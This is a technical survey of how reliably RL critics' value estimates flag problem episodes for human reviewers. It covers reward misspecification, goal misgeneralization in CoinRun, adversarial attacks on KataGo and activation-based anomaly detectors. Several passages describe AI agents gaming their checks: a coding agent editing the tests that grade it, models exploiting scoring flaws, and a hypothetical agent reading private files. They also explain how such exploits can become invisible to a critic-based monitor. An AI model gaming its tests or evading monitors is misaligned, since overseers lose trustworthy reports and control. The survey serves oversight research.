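A reviewer who starts with the lowest estimate reads the worst episode last. The estimates are off by 0.16 on average. A critic that rated every episode 0.20 too high would be further off on average but would put all three in the right order.

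Suppose the reviewer has time for only A and B, and checks the critic by rerunning both many times. The critic's estimates for these two are within 0.02 of the truth, so it looks accurate. To discover the error on C, the reviewer would have to also read some episodes that the critic rated highly. A random sample of those would let the reviewer estimate how many failures the list left out.

Large errors like the one on C may be common, because an agent that follows its critic favors actions the critic overrates, and critics tend to make larger errors in unfamiliar situations. The episodes that most need inspection may therefore have the least reliable estimates.

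### Noise in the lowest estimates

Even when errors are random and average zero, an episode with an extremely low estimate is probably not as bad as it looks. Reviewers select it partly for its low value and partly for an unlucky error. Let $\mu$ be the average value of all episodes, and suppose that true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected true value of an episode with the estimate $\hat V$ satisfies

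$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \hat V] - \mu = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\hat V - \mu)$$

If errors vary as much as true values, then on average half of an episode's apparent deviation from the mean is noise. For example, if the average value is 0.80, an episode with an estimate of 0.60 has an expected true value of 0.70.

The ranking is still useful. In the example of 1,000 episodes a day, the 150 episodes with the lowest estimates would include about 79 of the 150 with the lowest true values, compared with about 22 in a random selection of 150.

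Noise does more damage when it varies between kinds of task. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.05 in two kinds of task, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the first and 0.10 in the second. About 0.3% of estimates in the first kind fall more than 0.15 below the average, compared with 9% in the second. The second kind fills the review list even though its episodes are no worse. When an estimate is 0.15 below average, the expected true value is 0.13 below average in the first kind, but only 0.03 below in the second. Reviewers who know how noisy each kind is can apply the formula to each separately before ranking the episodes.

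Drops in value are noisier than individual value estimates because each drop combines the errors of two estimates. If every estimate in an episode has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest false drop averages about 0.18 in episodes of 100 steps and 0.23 in episodes of 1,000. Ranking episodes by their steepest drop will therefore favour long episodes.

### Drops that critics miss

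Critics for language models can get even the direction of a change wrong. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) marked nine points in each answer to a mathematics problem, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and estimated the true value at each point by generating 128 continuations. Between neighbouring points, a standard PPO critic's value moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.91% at the last. When the model wrongly decided in one answer that an equation had only one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

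These percentages give tiny changes the same weight as large ones, and the direction of a tiny change is hard to measure even with 128 continuations. Leaving out the noisiest comparisons barely raised accuracy, however. In a further test with the policy held fixed, a standard critic was right in 50.51% of all comparisons and 51.19% of those with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1. A critic designed to follow changes in value was right in 52.71% and 53.94%. The results don't show how often critics miss large drops, which matter most to a reviewer.

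The new design comes from a rule for how values change when the only reward is success or failure and there is no discounting:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

Each term on the left is the log-odds of success. The value falls when the model generates a token that is more common in attempts that go on to fail than in attempts that succeed. The *TPPO* critic adds up an adjustment for every token instead of estimating each value separately.

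The rule also affects how reviewers should compare drops in value. If a step is four times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, observing it divides the odds of success by four. This lowers a value of 0.80 to 0.50, but a value of 0.98 only to 0.92. When most episodes succeed, important warnings may therefore appear as small drops. Drops are easier to compare when measured as changes in log-odds.

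For ten randomly chosen problems, *SPPO* plotted a standard critic's values during correct and incorrect attempts. The curves typically overlapped until the last few tokens. Earlier in an attempt, such a critic's values may show how hard the problem is but reveal little about how well the attempt is going.

### Difficult tasks and bad behaviour

A low value may mean only that a task is hard. So far, the 60 bad episodes in the example of 1,000 have been the ones that fail an automatic check. Suppose instead that reviewers are looking for misconduct, such as an agent reading private files it doesn't need. Of the 1,000 tasks, 800 are easy, with a 98% chance of passing the check, and 200 are hard, with a 78% chance. The agent misbehaves on 3% of each kind of task, and its misconduct doesn't affect whether it passes the check.

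A perfectly accurate critic gives the lowest values at the start of an episode to those with hard tasks. Reviewers who read 150 of these low-value episodes find about 33 failures but only 4 or 5 cases of misconduct, no more than they would find in 150 episodes chosen at random.

Differences in task difficulty can hide misconduct even if misconduct lowers the value. Suppose each case lowers it by 0.10. On an easy task, the value falls to 0.88, which is still above the 0.78 of an honest attempt at a hard task. The 150 lowest values then belong to the 6 hard tasks with misconduct and 144 honest attempts at hard tasks, so reviewers find 6 of the 30 cases. If they first subtract the usual value for that kind of task, all 30 cases rank lowest.

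Reviewers could take this baseline from past attempts at similar tasks or from the critic's first estimate in the same episode. Neither fully removes the problem, because a coding agent may discover halfway through that a bug is much deeper than it looked, and the value will drop even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The advantage separates the effect of the agent's choice from that of its circumstances, but it requires reliable estimates of Q.

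A baseline may also need to account for what the agent has already achieved. In Crafter, where values fall as the agent succeeds, Naderi and colleagues found that 78.0% of episodes in which the agent collected a diamond ended in lava, compared with 64.2% of the others. Comparing all episodes at step 500 would mix agents that had little reward left to earn with agents that had made little progress.

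### Accurate predictions of the wrong reward

A critic can predict its reward perfectly and still mislead reviewers if the reward is a poor proxy for what people want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and also measured the true reward, the one the designers wanted. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents got less true reward, and in four of those the fall was abrupt.

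In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues trained agents to control cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. The paper doesn't report the critics' estimates, but an accurate critic of average speed would rate the blocked slip road highly.

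Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward doesn't ensure that a critic will flag the right episodes. Across 30 episodes from each agent they checked, Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true rewards in most of their simulations, even where training on the proxy had lowered the true reward. A critic that predicts the proxy reward might therefore rank one agent's episodes in roughly the right order, but fail to show that they were all worse than an earlier agent's. The exception was the motorway simulation, where the correlation was negative, so the critic would tend to put the best episodes at the top of the review list.

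Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly, in which an overseer has one trusted policy and must work out which other policies are problematic. Their detectors run the unknown policy, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same states, and turn the differences into a score. They don't use value estimates. The table gives the AUC for two of these scores.

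| Simulation and flaw in the proxy | Policies tested | Problematic | AUC, average difference | AUC, range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals given the wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, goals given the wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
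| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Neither score worked well everywhere, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The samples were also small. The first row compares only 21 pairs of policies, so one pair changes the AUC by almost 0.05. Both scores measure how unusual a policy is rather than how harmful, so they could also flag a policy that had improved on the trusted one.

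### When the critic learns the exploit

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found similar problems in language models, using an adapted set of simple grid worlds for testing AI safety. Training on the observed reward reliably increased that reward, but a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tool-use tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence that such training is associated with more reward hacking, but *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive and warns that such rates depend on the task and on the software around the model.

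Suppose a coding agent is stuck, with a value of 0.30, and edits the tests that will grade its work. The value jumps to 0.99. Reviewers could catch this if they look for sudden rises as well as drops. A wide spread of Q might also flag the edit, although the critic would assign its highest Q to that action. But once the agent edits the tests whenever it gets stuck, an accurate critic will account for the edit in advance, so the value will already be near 0.99 and will no longer jump.

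The value a critic learns to give an exploit may therefore depend on when the critic was last updated. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that first tried and failed to rewrite its tests, then went back to solving problems honestly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. A critic updated throughout training should give test rewriting a low value in the first phase and a high one in the last. The researchers discouraged the successful exploits by using a separate signal, taken from the model's internal activations, to reduce the exploits' advantage.

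Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used an agent's current critic to judge what the agent was about to become. Their method, MCVL, checks a new experience when its reward differs enough from what the agent's reward model predicted:

1. Train two copies of the agent for a short time, one with the new experience and one without it.
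2. Run both copies and score them with the original agent's reward model and critic, which stay fixed.
3. Discard the experience if the copy that learned from it gets the lower score.

In one test, an agent had to move a box upwards, but a faulty button gave a bonus that encouraged moving it down. Ordinary training led the agent to exploit the button. After 300 steps of practice in a version without the bonus, MCVL avoided the exploit in every run. Without this practice, it did no better than ordinary training. Across seven simulated tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

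The safeguard became unreliable when the researchers compared the agent before and after each single update, because the critic and reward model had already learned to value the exploit by the time the behaviour changed. An overseer who reads the live critic faces the same problem, so a copy of the critic saved before the exploit appeared may be more reliable.

MCVL has a guarantee similar to the margin for ranking episodes. If its scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true returns, it rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. But nothing ensures that $\varepsilon$ is small. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the course. If the critic has already learned to value the boosts, MCVL will not reject experiences that teach the agent to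 collect more of them.

### Delayed harm

Discounting can hide harm that is still far away. Naderi and colleagues' critic used a discount factor of 0.99, which halves a reward's weight about every 69 steps. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and a reward that far away keeps about 0.2% of its weight. A penalty of 2 at the end of such an episode would lower the value at the start by less than 0.004, which is too little for a reviewer to notice.

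Discounting also changes which episodes reviewers read first. With the same discount factor, a loss of 10 that is 500 steps away lowers the value by 0.07, while a loss of 1 that is 10 steps away lowers it by 0.90, so reviewers would read about the smaller loss first. The larger loss would lower the value by about 6 when it was 50 steps away, but that may be too late to prevent it.

Language-model developers often don't discount rewards, so a reward at the end of a long answer keeps its full weight. But no discount factor can account for harm that occurs after the episode ends. If a coding agent passes every test but leaves a security flaw that someone exploits a month later, the return that the critic learned to predict doesn't include that harm.

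### A critic for a different policy

A critic may also describe an agent that no longer exists. Suppose it knows the exact value function of an old policy, $\mu$, and the agent now follows $\pi$. The discounted TD errors in an episode still add up to the return minus the first estimate, as they did in the cup example. The average TD error after an action is that action's advantage under the old policy, so

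$$V^\pi(s) - V^\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

If the new agent is better by the same amount everywhere, the old critic's ranking is still correct. But suppose the old agent had a 50% chance of crossing a narrow bridge and an 80% chance of getting through a locked door, and the new agent's chances are 90% and 60%. Reviewers who follow the old critic will check the bridges when most of the failures are now at the doors.

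A negative TD error from the old critic still suggests that the new agent has done something that would have left the old agent worse off. This could help a reviewer who trusts the old policy, but it can also produce false alarms. For example, when the new agent heads for a bridge that it can cross easily, the old critic's value estimate drops because the old agent would probably have fallen.

Opryshko and colleagues faced the same mismatch, since their critic had never trained on the future policies it was scoring. They reduced their reliance on it by running each policy for $n$ steps, adding up the rewards predicted by the reward model, and using the critic only for what came after. If the largest errors of the reward model and the critic are $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$, the error in the score is at most

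$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_R = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_Q = 2$, this limit is 2.0 if overseers rely on the critic from the start, 1.37 after 100 steps and about 1.0 after 500. A longer run lowers the limit here because $\varepsilon_Q$ exceeds $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1. It would raise the limit if $\varepsilon_Q$ were below 1.

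### Reward shaping

Developers sometimes add rewards for intermediate progress to make a task easier to learn. The standard method is potential-based shaping, in which they choose a function $\Phi$ that scores each state and pay the agent for the change in that score:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are best. It does change the value function. When the shaped rewards are added up, the potentials in the middle of the episode cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, only the first and last remain:

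$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{T-t}\Phi(s_T)$$

In episodes that end, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, require the final potential to be zero. Taking averages then gives $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$ and $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Both shift by the same amount in each state, so the advantage doesn't change:

$$A'(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - V'(s) = A(s,a)$$

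If a critic's estimates shift by the same amount, its TD errors don't change either:

$$\delta'_t = \big[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \delta_t$$

Suppose the designers of the cup-carrying robot choose a potential that rises as the robot approaches the table.

| Step | Potential | Original estimate | Shaped reward | Shaped estimate | TD error with or without shaping |
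|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.50 | +0.70 |

From step 0 to step 1, the shaped estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.30 although nothing has gone wrong. A reviewer who looked at the raw drop would raise a false alarm, but one who used the TD error would not. In the extreme case where $\Phi$ equals the policy's true value function, the shaped value is zero in every state, so it contains no information about the agent's prospects, but the advantages and TD errors are unchanged.

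An overseer who knows the potential can add it back to recover the original values. Without it, the shaped numbers may be hard to interpret. Jenner and Gleave simplify shaped rewards by searching for a potential that makes them sparse or smooth. Their method recovered simple rewards from confusing ones in a grid world, but rewards learned from demonstrations or human-style preferences remained noisy.

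These results depend on the form of shaping. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that if the potential also depends on the action, so does the shift in Q. The spread across actions then changes. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews many methods that adapt their guidance during training. If the potential changes between two versions of a critic, the same state can get a different value even when the agent's prospects haven't changed.

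### Which readings survive

The table shows whether each reading is still useful under each kind of error. "Drop" means a negative TD error, and the last column ranks episodes by their lowest value. A ranking by steepest drop is as reliable as the drops.

| Source of error | Level | Drop | Spread across actions | Ranking by lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bias everywhere | Order survives, fixed thresholds fail | Yes, if there is no discounting, except at the last step | Yes | Yes |
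| The same increasing distortion everywhere | Order survives, fixed thresholds fail | Direction survives before the last step if there is no discounting or earlier reward | Best action survives, size does not | Yes |
| Bias that differs between episodes | No | Yes, if there is no discounting, except at the last step | Yes | No |
| Independent noise | Partly | Partly, with more false alarms in long episodes | Partly | Partly |
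| Task difficulty | Only with a baseline for the task | Yes, unless the difficulty emerges midway | Yes | Only with a baseline for the task |
| Successful reward hacking | No | No | May mark the moment, but favours the exploit | No |
| Harm beyond the reach of the discount | No | No | No | No |
| A critic for an old policy | Only if the agent changed evenly | Shows departures that would have hurt the old agent | Shows what mattered to the old agent | Only if the agent changed evenly |
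| Potential-based shaping | No, unless the overseer adds the potential back | Yes | Yes, if the potential depends only on the state | No, unless the overseer adds the potential back |

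## Do critics hold up in unfamiliar situations, and do they reflect the policy's goal?

Critics can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, and the values they assign don't reliably show what a policy will pursue. In a modified version of CoinRun, the policy walked past the spot that its critic valued most. A superhuman Go program estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in games it was about to lose. Detectors that measure how unfamiliar a state is can help overseers catch some of these errors, but they miss some kinds of novelty completely.

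### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that kept their skills in new situations but seemed to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from exploiting a proxy reward, because the reward is correct and the agent fails to collect it.

Their main example is a CoinRun agent that trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

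The critic had a similar problem. The researchers compared its average estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

A critic predicts how well the current policy will do, so a coin partway through a level should raise the value only a little if the policy tends to run past it. A coin at the end of the level should raise the value much more, because an agent beside it is about to earn the full reward of 10, while an agent beside a bare wall can earn almost nothing more. The critic gave about the same value to the end wall with and without the coin, so it had learned to predict reward from the surroundings instead of the coin.

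### A policy that walks past its critic's favourite spot

In training, an agent would end up in the same place whether it was heading for the coin, heading for the end wall or just moving right. Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't heading for it. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate the other two possibilities.

In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, and fell once the agent passed through. A policy that sought the states its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but the agent went through all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

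The two can differ because a PPO policy doesn't use the critic's estimates when it chooses an action. The critic influences the policy only during training, by helping to measure which actions turned out better than expected. The training levels had nothing beyond the wall, so the agent never had a chance to learn not to go there. Suppose the value falls from 9 at the wall to 5 beyond it. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, the TD error is

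$$0 + 0.999 \times 5 - 9 \approx -4$$

Further training would use this error to discourage the agent from walking through the wall, but a finished policy no longer learns. The problem arose even though this policy and critic used the same layers to process the image, so sharing a network doesn't prevent it.

An overseer who assumed the agent was heading where the critic's value was highest would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. The drop in value beyond the wall could also make a reviewer think the agent had suddenly changed course, when it was still just moving right.

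A critic may still show what training rewarded. Its value peaks at the wall where the coin used to be, and a high value there without the coin shows that training never separated the coin from the wall. Developers could discover this before deployment and add levels with moved coins, much as the negative values in Crafter pointed to a flaw in its rewards. They would still need to test the policy to learn where the agent will go.

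### What attribution can add

Langosco and colleagues also measured how sensitive the value was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. They ignored whether each pixel seemed to raise or lower the value, because the results were hard to interpret and saws sometimes appeared to raise it. They concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, though the coin might still have had some effect.

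Earlier attribution experiments on the moved-coin levels used features from a hidden layer, as the 2020 study of CoinRun had. One of the researchers behind the 2020 study agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but raised four points about the evidence from the critic:

- The model had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from a later version without the grey squares in the top left corner. The test images were therefore less familiar than the experimenters may have realised.
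- The experimenters used the modified levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effect on the value. They could have missed a coin feature whose effect was real but weaker in those levels. Selecting features in ordinary levels would test this.
- A coin feature could have less effect because the early layers detect the coin less strongly or because the later layers give the feature less weight. The cause is probably a mixture of both.
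- The images that activate a feature most are extreme examples. Most of them may contain a coin even if the feature responds only slightly to coins. In the 2020 study, a feature labelled as a saw or platform often responded to platforms with no saws.

These points show why an overseer shouldn't conclude that a critic ignores an object just because an attribution map doesn't highlight it. They don't affect the permeable-wall result, which depends on the critic's output and the agent's movements.

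### Inferring goals from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues' other experiments examined only the policy. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was trained to open chests with keys, which were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

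The researchers also proposed a way to infer goals from behaviour without a critic. It compares how well two kinds of explanation fit a record of behaviour $\tau$. One is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is a "device" that follows fixed rules with no goal. The probability of the record under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

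where $\eta(R)$ is the probability given to each possible goal in advance. If the agent earns little reward but this probability is higher than the one for devices, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong goal. The same calculation then gives the probability of each goal:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

In a simple grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that kept going to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to an agent that mostly wandered at random. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. It also needs tests that distinguish between those goals, since an agent's behaviour in ordinary CoinRun levels can't show whether it is heading for the coin or the wall.

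### Policies and critics represent different information

Many developers give the policy and critic separate networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two networks then come to represent different information. They measured this with mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and rises as one becomes more useful for predicting the other:

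$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The table shows how the information in each network's features differed from that in a shared network. The results are for PPO agents in Procgen, a set of games that includes CoinRun.

| What the features help to predict | Separate policy | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
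| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Whether to accept a part depends only on whether it is defective, but the critic also needs the number of parts left to predict the return. If each correct decision earns a reward of 1 and the agent makes no mistakes, the value is 2 with two parts left and 10 with ten left, even if the next action is the same.

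If a critic's features detect a hazard, an overseer therefore can't assume that the policy responds to it. The policy may have discarded that information because it didn't help with choosing actions in training. The policy may also respond to something the critic's features miss, since those features held less information about actions.

The critic's extra information about individual levels may also be a weakness, because a critic can use it to memorise how training levels turn out. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much a policy's average return can fall in new levels. The limit is tighter when the policy's features contain less information about which level it is in. The proof doesn't cover the critic's accuracy, so a policy could cope well with new levels while its critic gives poor estimates.

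### Different futures with the same value

Even a perfectly accurate Q-function may not show where an agent is heading, because it reduces all the agent's possible futures to a single number for each action. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this with a small example. An agent chooses between two rooms, each with one exit that gives a reward of 2 and another that gives a reward of 1. The best return is 2 in either room, so entering either one has a Q-value of 2. The starting state therefore has a value of 2 whichever room the agent will enter, and that value can't be used to predict its choice.

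The proof covers problems with more than one best policy, but the difficulty is more general. Let $H$ record how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. If $R$ is the reward for each state and action, then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

Many different sets of visits can add up to the same Q. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 and a 50% chance of a reward of 2 both have an expected return of 1. An overseer might care a great deal about the difference if the second option breaks something the reward doesn't measure when it fails.

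Overseers with a simulator can run the policy forward to see what it does. But as Yau and colleagues point out, those runs may differ from the futures that shaped the Q-values, perhaps because the training data was unrepresentative or the environment has since changed. Their solution is to learn $H$ alongside Q. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, the update is

$$H_{s,a} \leftarrow H_{s,a} + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H_{s',a^*} - H_{s,a}\big)$$

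Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the current visit, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q in $s'$. If the agent stores its values in a table and both $H$ and Q start at zero, they always agree exactly, but with neural networks they agree only approximately.

Yau and colleagues used this method to explain why a poorly trained blackjack agent stopped taking cards too early. Its $H$ gave too much weight to futures in which it went over 21. Developers have to record $H$ during training, because they can't reconstruct it from the finished Q-function. Even a recorded $H$ wouldn't have shown whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the wall, since the expected future would have included both.

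### A Go program that was sure it was winning

KataGo plays Go far better than any human when it has enough time to search. Its network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The more "visits" KataGo uses per move, the more it searches. KataGo learned from games against itself, so its value estimates are most reliable for positions like the ones in those games.

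In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat the Go AI KataGo. The strongest opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, even though it loses to human amateurs. It wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The opponent's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

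KataGo's value estimate usually fell too late for it to save the game. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 lost games at each of two levels of search and identified the last move at which KataGo could still have won. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that move with less search and 8.4 moves after it with more. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, also describes KataGo's estimates staying high for many moves after it could no longer win.

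Another opponent beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early. KataGo lost 247 of 250 games, but after its final move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. KataGo's network also predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

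The opponent's network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%, so a neural network can evaluate these positions accurately if it has trained on similar ones. Some of KataGo's error may come from training against itself and then facing a different kind of player. But this can't explain all of it, because KataGo's opponent had reached some positions from which no good player would lose.

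A reviewer who started with the lowest-valued games would have read these last. Checking for disagreement between the policy and the critic, as in CoinRun, might not have helped either, because KataGo's move suggestions and value estimates could both be wrong at once.

More search sometimes corrected the mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it didn't find a winning move even with a billion visits.

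Checking one Go program's judgment against another's may not help, because several programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the opponent beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

### How far training repaired KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, KataGo with search won all 50 test games against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired network.

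In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer. The table shows how often a newly trained opponent won by capturing a ring of stones.

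| Network | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training against opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The win rates show that the repairs worked well against known opponents but left the networks vulnerable to new ones. New attacks also took more computation against the repaired networks than against the original. The win rates don't form a simple trend, because each opponent had a different amount and kind of training. The tests stop at May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable today's KataGo is.

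In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself and come in a vast number of variations. The developer argues that what the network learns from ordinary positions doesn't carry over well enough to rings, so fixing one variation leaves many others.

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness involving the rule against repeating a position. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the rule changed, although the rule decided who would win. The rule matters so rarely that the network had apparently learned to ignore it. Overseers could look for similar blind spots by changing one fact that should affect the outcome and checking whether the value changes, as Naderi and colleagues did in Crafter.

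### Measuring unfamiliarity separately from value

A network's activations may show that a situation is unusual even when its value estimate doesn't. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The activations were similar in layer 25 but very different in a few parts of layer 26. They didn't use this difference to build a detector, but other researchers have used activations to measure how unfamiliar a state is.

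Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a detector for Atari games. It uses the policy network's features and ignores the value estimate:

1. Record the features for many ordinary states, and compress them to 50 numbers per state.
2. Group the states by the action that the policy chose.
3. For each action $c$, calculate the average features $\mu_c$ and their covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together.
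4. Measure how far a new state's features $f(s)$ are from the closest group.
5. Flag the state if the distance is above a threshold.

The measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(s) = \min_c\,\big(f(s)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}\big(f(s)-\mu_c\big)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies less. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds $2^2/0.25 = 16$. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of ordinary states will have a distance below 5.99, so with that threshold only the second deviation would be flagged. With 50 features, the 95% threshold is about 67.5.

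Zhang and colleagues also tested a robust version, which calculates the averages and covariances from the most tightly clustered states so that a few strange states in the reference data don't widen the range that counts as normal.

They tested the detectors on equal numbers of normal and abnormal states, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The abnormal states had random noise, small changes designed to mislead the policy, or images from a different game. The table shows some of the results.

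| Game | Abnormal states | Standard version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Slight random noise | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Breakout | Changes designed to mislead the policy | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Breakout | Images from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Asterix | Images from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Fishing Derby | Images from Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Tutankham | Images from Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |

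The robust version was usually better, often by a wide margin. But in Asterix it did worse than guessing on images from Space Invaders, which a person could immediately see came from another game. A policy network keeps the information it needs to choose actions, so its features may look ordinary even when the image is obviously strange.

The detectors were less reliable while the agent was still learning. The policy's features changed during training, so the researchers had to keep updating the description of a normal state. Neither version of the detector consistently beat a simpler one that ignored how the features varied together.

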